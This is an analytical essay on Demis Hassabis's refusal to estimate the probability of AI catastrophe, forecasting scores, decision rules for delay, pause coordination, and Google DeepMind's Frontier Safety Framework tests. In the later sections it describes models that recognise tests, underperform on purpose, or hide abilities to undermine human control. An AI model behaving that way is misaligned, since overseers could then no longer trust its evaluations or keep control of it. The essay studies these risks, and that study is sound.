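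A forecast of catastrophe gets much less of this feedback and has to account for more. It depends on when AGI arrives and what happens afterwards, which Hassabis called "uncharted territory" in a talk transcribed by the World Economic Forum. It also depends on how people respond to the danger. A convincing estimate of 40% might frighten governments into reducing the risk, which would then make the forecaster look wrong.

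But nobody has built AGI before, so the forecast of its date has no reference class either. The date also depends on human decisions, including those of Hassabis and Pichai, and people may not agree on when AGI has arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 people put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Because the question's terms defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

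Hassabis proposes a much harder test. He told Fridman that he would try a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then give a few hundred of the world's best experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. He would also look for great leaps, such as a system coming up with relativity when it knew only what people had written by 1900. These tests are demanding, but nobody has agreed to accept their results as decisive, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that the companies won't.

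Hassabis's AGI forecast has a better basis than a forecast of catastrophe would, but only by degree. That difference would justify giving a much wider range for catastrophe. It is harder to see how it justifies giving a number for AGI and none at all for the outcome he most wants to prevent.

### Keeping score

It would also be hard to show that Hassabis's number was any good. Forecasters earn trust through calibration, meaning that things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. To check a weather forecaster, one counts how often it rained on the days she gave a 20% chance of rain.

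The Brier score penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 10%. If there is no catastrophe, their penalties are 0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.1² = 0.01. The optimist scores better, but she would do so nine times out of ten even if the true chance were exactly 10%. If there is a catastrophe and anyone survives to score the forecasts, the penalties are 0.98 and 0.81, and the pessimist scores better.

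One outcome reveals very little about which of the two is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records on other questions can't settle it when the events are rare. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score.

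The figure of a trillion forecasts depends partly on the setup, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and most of the difference in their scores is luck. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation gives somewhat under a hundred thousand, which is still more than anyone is likely to make. For a forecaster who never goes below 10%, the number falls to about a thousand. A long record might therefore be enough to identify someone who habitually exaggerates small risks to Hinton's level, but hardly enough to distinguish a person who says 1% from one who says 0.01%. Skill at forecasting elections also might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

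Some scoring rules also give unsure forecasters a reason to err on the high side. Under the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this is one of several things that raise estimates of extinction risk, another being that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

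All this supports Hassabis's refusal to give a number. People would give his number great weight because of his Nobel Prize and his job, but he has no record of forecasting catastrophes that could justify that weight. The same is true when he calls the risk "non-negligible", though, and nobody can score that word for accuracy.

### People who did answer

Legg had already answered the question in 2011, in a written interview for the online forum LessWrong. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 2028 estimate is the best known, and TIME later reported it. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

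Legg agreed with nearly everything in Hassabis's argument but still gave a probability. His range spans a factor of ten, which avoids false precision but shows that he was not thinking of one in a thousand. He also ranked AI against pathogens, which said something useful about priorities without needing a number. Answering was easier for him because DeepMind was then a small start-up with no products, and few journalists were looking to put its founders' remarks in a headline.

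Pichai went on Fridman's podcast in June 2025, a month before Hassabis. He gave no figure either, but he said that the underlying risk was pretty high and that he had faith in humanity to rise to meet it. Most people would take "pretty high" to mean a much greater risk than Hassabis's "non-negligible", but nobody can tell from these remarks whether the two men disagreed about the danger or had the same probability in mind and described it differently.

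Dario Amodei's 25% shows that someone can give a number and still run a leading AI company, but his figure has neither a definite outcome nor a deadline. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, gave a fairly definite outcome and a deadline but no number. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. By the end of 2029 everyone should know whether this has happened. If it hasn't, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was, because "high" could mean 20% or 80%.

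A forecast that others can learn from needs an outcome, a deadline and at least a rough probability. Hinton's forecast has all three, as does Alexander's 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100. Hassabis objected to the precision of p(doom), but a better objection would have been that it is badly defined. Fridman, for example, asked him for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, which would include nuclear war, and Hassabis answered about AI.

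### Numbers, words and trust

Numbers can also confuse people. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. If a senior regulator can consider a 15% chance of doom optimistic, Hassabis has some reason to doubt that a number would better inform the public.

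He might also fear that people would trust him less if he gave a wide range. The best evidence on this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

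On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 among people who saw the estimate alone and 4.31 among those who also saw the range, a difference that could be due to chance. It averaged 3.51 among those who read the verbal caveat. Trust in the writers of the report fell slightly with the verbal caveat, from 4.55 to 4.19, and did not fall with the range.

A second experiment used only the unemployment figure. The verbal caveat again reduced trust in the number, but this time not in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues also varied the size of the uncertainty, using wider or narrower ranges and the words "slightly", "somewhat" and "a lot". This made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, so readers may pay little attention to which adverb a writer chooses.

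These results suggest that a speaker can express uncertainty in numbers without losing much trust, and that vague words are riskier. But they concern facts about the past and present that statisticians had measured, such as how many people were unemployed in a particular quarter, whereas nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe. Every participant in these two experiments also saw a central estimate, so neither tested what happens when an expert declines to give one. And the participants read the whole range in a short, neutral text. If Hassabis said "between 1% and 30%", many people would probably read it in a headline about the head of an AI laboratory and a 30% chance of extinction.

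## Cautious optimism as a rule for deciding

Hassabis gives no probability, but that would matter less if he had a good rule for deciding without one, and he thinks he does. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that with this much uncertainty and "huge stakes both ways", the "only rational, sensible approach" was to proceed with cautious optimism. He meant an end to disease and scarcity on one side and the p(doom) scenarios on the other. A year later, in the July 2026 essay proposing a standards body, he called cautious optimism "the sensible and correct strategy", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

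### From uncertainty to action

The argument starts from two premises, that nobody knows how AI will turn out and that it could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. Neither premise is a reason to go ahead rather than wait. Suppose a new drug might cure people or kill them, and nobody knows the odds. A patient with a month to live should probably take it, while someone with a mild form of the disease should wait for the trial results. Both face the same uncertainty about the drug, but their prospects without it are very different. Hassabis therefore needs a third premise about what happens to humanity if developers hold back, and his is that humanity's position is rather like the dying patient's.

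Hassabis also needs a reason for his optimism, since uncertainty about the outcome doesn't justify expecting a good one. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he suspected the risk was significant but thought things would go well as long as people had time to do the job properly. Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis likewise called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

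By Hassabis's own account, people do not have that time. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that he wrote in the July essay that the world was not giving itself "the time and space" to get AI right. If so, his reason for optimism no longer holds, at least for now. He could reply that he expects people to make the time once they see the need, and that he proposed the standards body to help them do so. He may be right, but this is a forecast about politics, where he has no special expertise.

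### Three other rules

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed to the weak form, which says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. Hassabis follows this rule when he asks for more safety research and testing. Under the strong form, anyone who wants to do something potentially catastrophic must first show that it is safe. Developers would have to stop well short of AGI, because nobody can yet show that people could control it. But a ban on AI could also be dangerous, since AI might prevent the next great pandemic. Anyone who wanted a ban would have to show that it was safe, so the strong form would forbid both building AI and banning it.

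A second rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call maximin. The worst outcome of building AGI is that everyone dies. On most accounts, the worst outcome of not building it is that humanity survives with a damaged climate and a lot of disease. Someone who followed maximin would not build AGI.

The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores probability, so anyone who followed it would never board an aeroplane. Hassabis cannot easily use this objection, because he would have to argue that the worst outcome is too unlikely to settle the matter, and he declines to say how likely it is. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it reasonable only when probabilities cannot be reliably estimated, the other options carry intolerable risks, and the chooser cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees. Hassabis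 accepts that nobody can estimate the probability, and extinction is surely intolerable. He fails to meet Rawls's conditions only because he cares enormously about the gains. His case for going ahead therefore depends much more on the size of the benefits than on the uncertainty he usually emphasises.

One could also deny that a world without AGI is safe, since an engineered pathogen might kill everyone in that world too. The worst outcomes with and without AGI would then be equally bad, and maximin would provide no basis for choosing between them.

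A third rule is to delay while learning continues. If developers wait and AGI turns out to have been safe, the benefits come late, but if they go ahead and it turns out to be deadly, people can't recover from the mistake. Waiting makes sense when people will probably learn something in the meantime that would change what they do, and when the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents. However, researchers find out how advanced systems misbehave partly by building them, so a complete halt might also stop much of the learning.

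### What a year would have to be worth

Some invented numbers make the choice clearer. Suppose that a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, because researchers would use the time to improve safeguards. Suppose also that it would cost 0.2% of the value at stake, because the benefits would come a year later. If the probability of catastrophe without the delay is p, the delay saves 0.1 × p of that value. It pays if

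0.1 × p > 0.002, which means p > 0.02.

The delay is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. Hassabis's term "non-zero" covers both a 1% risk, at which the delay's losses are twice its benefits, and a 10% risk, at which its benefits are five times its losses.

Estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament fall on both sides of this threshold. With these invented figures, the median AI expert, who put the risk at 3%, should accept the delay, while the median superforecaster, who put it at 0.38%, should refuse it, even though both agree that the risk is not zero.

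Now suppose developers could remove the same tenth of the risk with a safety test that gives up 0.0005% of the value at stake. The test is worth running whenever the risk is above 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The superforecaster's estimate is 76 times that, so she and the AI expert should both want the test without first settling their disagreement.

In each case, the threshold is the loss the measure causes divided by the share of the risk it removes. Those two figures matter as much as p, and nobody knows them well either. If a year's delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if p were above 20%.

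The harm from delaying AGI also depends on whose lives count. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If only people now living counted, and AGI would end all death on the day it arrived (an absurdly generous assumption), a year's delay would lose 0.75% of those lives and be worthwhile only if the risk were above 7.5%. If people over the next 10,000 years counted equally, a year would be 0.01% of the total and the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Two people could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about delay because one cares more about future generations.

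Hassabis can therefore justify much of his position without putting a number on the risk. He told Fridman that probably ten times as much work was needed on defining and reducing the risks, and that work would be worth doing at almost any probability he might have in mind. But going ahead at full speed also means deciding not to delay, and to defend that decision he needs to know roughly whether the risk is nearer 0.2% or 20%, or else show that a delay would not help or could not happen. He has argued at different times that a pause would not help and that nobody could arrange one.

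### Whether humanity needs AI

Hassabis told Fridman that, given climate change, ageing and pressure on resources, he would be "really worried for humanity" if he did not know that something like AI was coming. "How would we solve all those other problems?" he asked. If he is right, delaying AI is much more harmful than it looks, and people who want to hold it back are also taking a risk.

The premise is partly true. Without a treatment, ageing will kill most people alive today, and AlphaFold has already helped biologists. Hassabis also suggested to Fridman that AI could give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, which would reduce other threats to survival. He added that this would work only if the AI was reliable, and called it an "interlocking problem".

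But the premise supports AI in general better than it supports AGI in the next few years. Hassabis would have preferred AGI to arrive about ten years later, so he can't have thought the wait would be ruinous. Climate change and scarce resources are grave problems, but neither is likely to wipe out humanity before 2040, so people have some time to be careful.

People could also do much more about some of these problems with what they already have. Engineers know how to build solar panels and nuclear reactors, but getting people to pay for them or accept them nearby is often the slow part. Hassabis partly anticipated this objection when he told Fridman that society would probably need new institutions to share out what AI produces, but that creating abundance had to come first, since nobody can distribute what does not exist. That is fair, but it doesn't follow that only AGI could create enough.

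To turn "how would we solve them?" into an argument, Hassabis would have to estimate how much faster people would solve these problems with AGI than without it. He would then have to weigh that gain against the chance of catastrophe, which is again the missing number.

### From the pause letter to "I think so"

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hassabis didn't sign it. He later told Mallaby that he thought a pause was no use unless the whole world joined, including China, and he wanted to know who would have monitored it. He also thought it might make things worse. He argued that chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so by the end a clever teenager in a garage might have as much computing power as a data centre has now. In his view, the race would then be among strangers instead of a handful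 of companies whose leaders all know each other.

This is a good objection to long pauses that do not restrict hardware. If he is right, such a pause would add to the risk, so no probability of catastrophe, however high, would justify it. The objection is weaker against a six-month pause, because chips do not improve very much in that time, and it does not apply to a pause that also covers chips and data centres.

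The hunger strikers of September 2025 asked for something different. Guido Reichstadter was fasting outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, began a strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he ended his strike on the advice of two doctors after fainting, while a second London striker, Denys Sheremet, planned to continue. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic* describes the demand as a promise not to release new models. That would be much weaker, because a company could keep building models for its own use.

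Hassabis does not seem to have answered the strikers himself. But at Davos four months later, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him almost the same thing, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West alone would be no use, and that the world would have to agree "at least on some kind of minimum standards". In his session with Dario Amodei that week, he said it might be good to go slightly more slowly than even he was predicting, "so that we can get this right societally", but that this would need coordination.

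The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), thought this was easy for Hassabis to say, since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Wright has a point, because Hassabis said only what he would advocate and didn't promise that DeepMind would stop.

His answer still gives some idea of how large he thinks the risk is. A pause would have serious downsides, so someone who thought the danger tiny would have little reason to want one, even if everyone joined. Under the invented figures for a year's delay, he would favor a pause only if he put the risk above 2%. He was also thinking about jobs and regulation, so we can't work out his p(doom) from his answer, but it suggests he had a figure higher than one in ten thousand in mind.

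### Whether everyone would stop

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing no matter what the others do. But if Hassabis meant what he told Chang, he would rather stop once the others had. That would put him in what game theorists call an assurance game, which is much easier to solve. The companies would mostly need to know that their rivals were willing to stop, and then be able to check that they had.

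Trazzi's demand makes sense on this view. He told Business Insider that if enough leaders made the promise in public, "you get global coordination around a pause". But if some of them secretly preferred to race, their promises would be worth very little without inspection, and Hassabis's question about who would do the monitoring would still need an answer.

By the autumn of 2026 the leaders had come close to making such statements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Hassabis's July proposal allowed for a coordinated slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Fortune (2026) reports that in the same month employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort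 to build the tools for pacing AI development, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

On 12 September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, also supported him, writing on X that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

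Amodei proposed to coordinate among democratic countries and leave China out, while tightening controls on the chips that American companies sell there. He had told the Davos audience that if Chinese developers could not get the chips, the matter would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out. Leaving China out was significant because Hassabis had insisted in 2023, and again at Davos, that a pause without the whole world was useless. Either Hassabis had relaxed that condition by September, perhaps because he thought chip controls would provide enough time, or China was one of the details he wanted to refine.

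The other obstacles were domestic. President Trump dismissed the executives' warnings as "negative forces", according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), and several Republicans feared that regulation would hand the race to China. None of the leading companies was willing to slow down alone. Some critics questioned Amodei's motives, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, pointed out that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability. Fear of liability does not make a slowdown a bad idea, and it gives executives a reason to keep their promises.

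Governments could more plausibly agree on minimum standards, the least that Hassabis asked for at Davos, than on a worldwide pause. The American and Chinese governments planned to discuss AI safety during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. But China was wary of any American attempt to impose rules, and it encourages its companies to release open models, which anyone can download and modify. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so a common standard would have to apply beforehand.

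Even if everyone else agreed, Hassabis could no longer order DeepMind to stop. Trazzi would now have to take his demand to Kavukcuoglu and Pichai.

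## What the scientific method can and cannot settle about AI risk

If nobody can arrange a slowdown, researchers will have to study the dangers of AI while companies keep building it. Hassabis thinks the scientific method is the best tool they have. In his conversation with Manyika, published in 2026, he said people should use it to understand AI's limitations, capabilities and risks, base guardrails on what they learn, and study how well those guardrails work. He contrasted this with "a more hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later", which he thought had its place, but not with a technology this consequential.

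### From a worry to a measurement

The claim that AI could help terrorists is too vague to test. A researcher has to narrow it, perhaps to the claim that a certain model would let people with basic laboratory training complete a dangerous procedure that they could not complete with textbooks and a search engine. She can give a harmless version of the procedure to two groups, only one of which has the model, and compare how far they get. The result could show that her claim is false. If the model does help, the company can change it or restrict who uses it, and she can run the test again. A p(doom), or estimated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, is much harder to check because almost nothing short of a catastrophe would provide much evidence about it.

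Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he worried about two dangers on different timescales: people misusing AI, and systems escaping human control as they become more autonomous. Researchers can study misuse with volunteers and today's models, but loss of control is harder to study because the systems that would pose the greatest danger do not exist yet.

In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis called AI "an engineering science". Astronomers study stars that already exist, but AI researchers have to build a system before they can examine it. Even people who dislike the hacker's attitude therefore have to do some building first, but they can choose how much to learn from one system before they build the next.

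This also limits what Hassabis's tenfold increase in research could achieve. He didn't say whether he meant ten times the money, the people or the computing power. More researchers could run more tests at once and invent better ones, but they can't test a model that nobody has trained yet. The increase would most help work that carries over from one model to the next, such as methods for working out what happens inside a neural network.

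### What the laboratory's safety researchers assume

Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, including Legg, published the laboratory's fullest account of the problem, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. They concentrate on harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. For most technologies, they think developers can largely "observe and mitigate" by releasing a product in stages, watching for trouble and fixing it. They reject this approach for severe harm because the first problem developers observe could be the disaster itself.

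Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four kinds:

- misuse, when a person uses AI to do harm;
- misalignment, when an AI system knowingly does something harmful that its developers did not intend;
- mistakes, when a system does harm without realising it;
- structural risks, when harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

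The paper offers technical measures only against misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, developers would look for dangerous abilities in their models and keep malicious users from accessing them. They would address misalignment by first trying to train a model that behaves well, then monitoring and restricting it in case the training has failed.

Shah and colleagues also state their assumptions. They expect developers to go on using roughly today's methods, see no reason for AI to stop at human ability, and consider very powerful systems plausible by 2030. They allow that AI may accelerate its own development. Their last assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is that capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. The scientific programme depends heavily on this assumption, because if each system is only somewhat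 more capable than the one before, tests on today's model provide some evidence about tomorrow's. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because if AI multiplies the research effort, several steps could follow one another within months.

A technical paper can reasonably leave out structural risks, but these include a danger that Hassabis himself emphasises. He told the Stanford audience that the laboratories were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a laboratory could carry out every measure in the paper and still face that dilemma.

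### Thresholds set in advance

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns part of this programme into company procedure. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, is the fourth version since May 2024. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), three Google staff called version 3.0 a "scientific and evidence-based approach" to AI risk when the company announced it.

The framework centres on what Google calls critical capability levels. To set one, staff work out the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need to do so if nobody took precautions. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels, in some areas of danger, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

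A model might pass a critical level between rounds of testing, so Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels. If a model crosses an alert threshold, staff examine it more closely and draw up a plan. If it reaches a critical level, they must write a safety case, which is an argument, open to scrutiny, that safeguards have made the risk acceptably low. Google cannot release the model outside the company until its own reviewers accept the safety case, but can keep developing it.

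One of Google's rules lets staff raise an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if they judge that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is awkward for a scientific procedure, because experimenters normally fix their criterion before they see the result to avoid the temptation to move it afterwards. Raising the threshold will sometimes be right, since a test can turn out to be easier than its designers thought. But unless Google publishes the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, outsiders cannot tell whether the change was justified.

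### One danger, from threat to result

Google's tests of whether AI can speed up AI research are an example of this procedure. The threat is that a model able to do researchers' work would soon help produce much more capable models, faster than society could learn to govern them. Anyone who stole the model would also be able to speed up AI research.

Google sets two critical levels for this danger. A model reaches the lower level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. For a model at the higher level, Google recommends the fourth of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND, but says the whole industry would have to adopt this.

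One of the tests is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the independent evaluator METR. A model scores 0 on a task if it does no better than the code it starts with, and 1 if it matches a human expert's solution. According to Google's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model averaged 1.27, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it had to speed up a program that adapts a language model to new data. The original program took 300 seconds, the expert's version took 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's took 47. Google still concluded that the model was below the alert threshold.

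A model can beat the expert by a factor of two without setting off an alert because these tasks leave out part of what a research team does. A computer can score the tasks automatically, so the model can try many variations, while a team also has to decide what is worth trying and wait for large experiments to finish. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The work would then take 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so the team would progress about 1.6 times as fast.

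By October 2026 Google was also looking at its own research, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it with people still involved. Google's rules allow this kind of evidence on the grounds that no outsider is likely to try much harder than Google to automate AI research. It is better evidence than results from a set of short tasks, but only Google can collect it.

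Another problem is that a model reaches the lower critical level only when it "has been used" to speed up progress, and by then the danger has already begun. Any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold, so the power to raise that threshold matters more.

In tests for cyberattacks, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, as ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records. On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Evidently a company can hold back a product over safety concerns, at least for a while, which counts in favour of Hassabis's approach.

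### What a passed test leaves open

Safety tests can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and never succeed. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of succeeding, 1,000 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But if people made a million attempts a day, a rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 successes daily. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

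Even that calculation assumes that attackers will try the same things as the testers. Someone with better prompts, extra software or more computing power may get more out of the model than its makers did. Google says it tries to allow for this by giving its models more tools and computing power in tests.

An AI system that scores zero on a test may still be close to gaining the ability being tested. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that DeepMind's first game-playing system could not win a single point at the video game Pong for what felt like six months. It kept losing 21–0, the company's money was running out, and he wondered whether they were 10 or 20 years too early. Then it won a point, soon it was winning games, and the same approach went on to master other Atari games. He added that once an AI system has a foothold, researchers can usually improve it from there. A dangerous ability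 could develop the same way, and anyone testing for it would record reassuring zeros almost until it appeared.

Testing is also difficult because a model may recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. An AI system might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. According to its model card, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved reliably. One of them was about how often its overseers checked on it.

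When Google assessed whether Argon could help people make weapons of mass destruction, it also considered whether the model knew it was being tested and whether it was underperforming on purpose. Google's framework also has a tracked level for models whose stealth and awareness mean that Google "cannot rule out" them significantly undermining human control. This wording rightly makes uncertainty a reason for more safeguards. But a model that was good at hiding its abilities might also hide them in the test for stealth.

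### The experiment nobody can run

The most important hypothesis is that people can keep control of a system more capable than themselves. A decisive experiment would have to give such a system a real opportunity to escape control, and if the hypothesis were false, the experimenters might not be able to try again.

During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere alight. They could not test this safely, but they knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate that the fire would not sustain itself. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave, so AI researchers cannot replace a dangerous experiment with a calculation.

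Researchers can test AI risk partially by studying weaker models, placing a model in a simulated company with fake opportunities to cheat, or training a small model to deceive and checking whether their methods catch it. These experiments can show that a safeguard fails, which is very useful. They can also show that a safeguard will keep working, but only if the next system resembles the last one, which is the continuity that Shah and colleagues assume.

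In November 2022 Hassabis compared some people in his field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material", as Time recalled. A chemist can learn from textbooks which materials explode, but AI researchers often have to discover a system's dangers by experimenting with it. That is a reason to run small experiments, but the pressure to compete at the frontier pushes researchers toward larger ones.

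### How much risk is acceptable

Even perfect measurements would not determine how much risk to accept. Google has to decide this repeatedly, because its framework allows a release once the remaining risk is at an "acceptable level". For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google judges that stricter security is probably not worth slowing innovation. That may be right, but it is a value judgement about whether to accept more danger for faster progress, and the people who would suffer from a cyberattack have no say in it.

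Google DeepMind acknowledges that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". One outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's April version an improvement but criticized its thin governance section and continued reliance on internal judgment.

Google may also consider what rivals have released. If another company's public model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds little risk. This is a sound way to measure the difference Google makes, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all the others.

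Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because of a lack of data, but the company still thought them worth attempting. Hassabis cites the same kind of uncertainty as his reason for giving no estimate of catastrophe. Some of the difference is because a particular kind of attack is easier to analyse than the risk to humanity as a whole. Still, his company's safety staff evidently do not think a rough estimate is ridiculous just because the data are poor.

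### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by about a hundred experts with the backing of some thirty countries, calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to do anything, especially if AI capabilities advance quickly.

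Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence is dangerous. Tobacco companies spent years calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful, although epidemiologists had linked it to lung cancer by 1950. These calls sounded scientific, and they delayed regulation. Casper and colleagues also point out that the available evidence is biased, because AI companies choose what to disclose about their systems, and harms that are familiar or easy to measure get more study than unprecedented ones. Someone who insists on evidence of loss of control before acting is unlikely to get it in time.

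The tobacco comparison has limits. By the 1960s epidemiologists could measure deaths from smoking, but there is no such data on an AI takeover, so a sceptic who asks for better evidence today may be right. Google also publishes tests that reflect badly on its own models, which tobacco companies avoided doing with their products. But the comparison doesn't require bad faith, since a sincere request for more research causes the same delay.

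In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding, not hype, should guide AI rules. A government that regulates on a guess can do real damage and may spend its limited attention on the wrong danger. They want policy to help produce evidence faster rather than wait for it, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and disclose their safety practices, and by protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

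Casper and colleagues also want the first regulations to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for them. The two groups agree on much of what governments should do now, and disagree mainly about what to do if the evidence remains weak. Casper and colleagues worry more that regulators will use weak evidence as a reason to hold back, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more about rules that go beyond what is known.

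Hassabis's view on research is close to that of Casper and colleagues, but on regulation he sounds more like Bommasani and colleagues. He has said that people should not wait until the eve of AGI to study the dangers, which is close to his own laboratory's rejection of "observe and mitigate". On regulation, he told the Stanford audience that rules should follow "where the actual risk is" instead of a perceived risk that turns out to be wrong, and that a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly have been a mistake. He also wanted government to act urgently, and thought that the leading laboratories should inform the rules because they see what is happening.

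That is a sensible division of labour if the risk becomes clear early enough. But Hassabis also said at Stanford that the science was not settled and that leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of checks. If regulators wait for them to agree, his position leads to the delay that Casper and colleagues describe, whatever he intends. To avoid that, he would have to say which measures governments should take while scientists still disagree. Rules that force companies to produce and share evidence are the obvious candidates, because they would be useful whichever side turned out to be right.

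### Enough time

In *Google DeepMind's CEO Thinks AI Will Make Humans Less Selfish* (2025), Hassabis told Steven Levy of Wired he was confident that people could deal with the risks if they had "enough time" and used the scientific method carefully. Levy pointed out that Hassabis's own timeline for AGI left little time for care. Hassabis agreed, and said the company was putting more resources into security and into research on controlling and understanding its systems.

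His candid answer did not remove the difficulty. In May 2026 he still expected AGI in about 2030, and he told the Stanford audience that progress was outpacing understanding. Google has revised its safety framework roughly every eight months. At that pace it would make about six more revisions before 2030, each a chance to correct mistakes in the previous one. Six revisions might be enough to improve a test for cyberattacks, but they seem very few for learning how to control machines that may by then be more capable than their makers.

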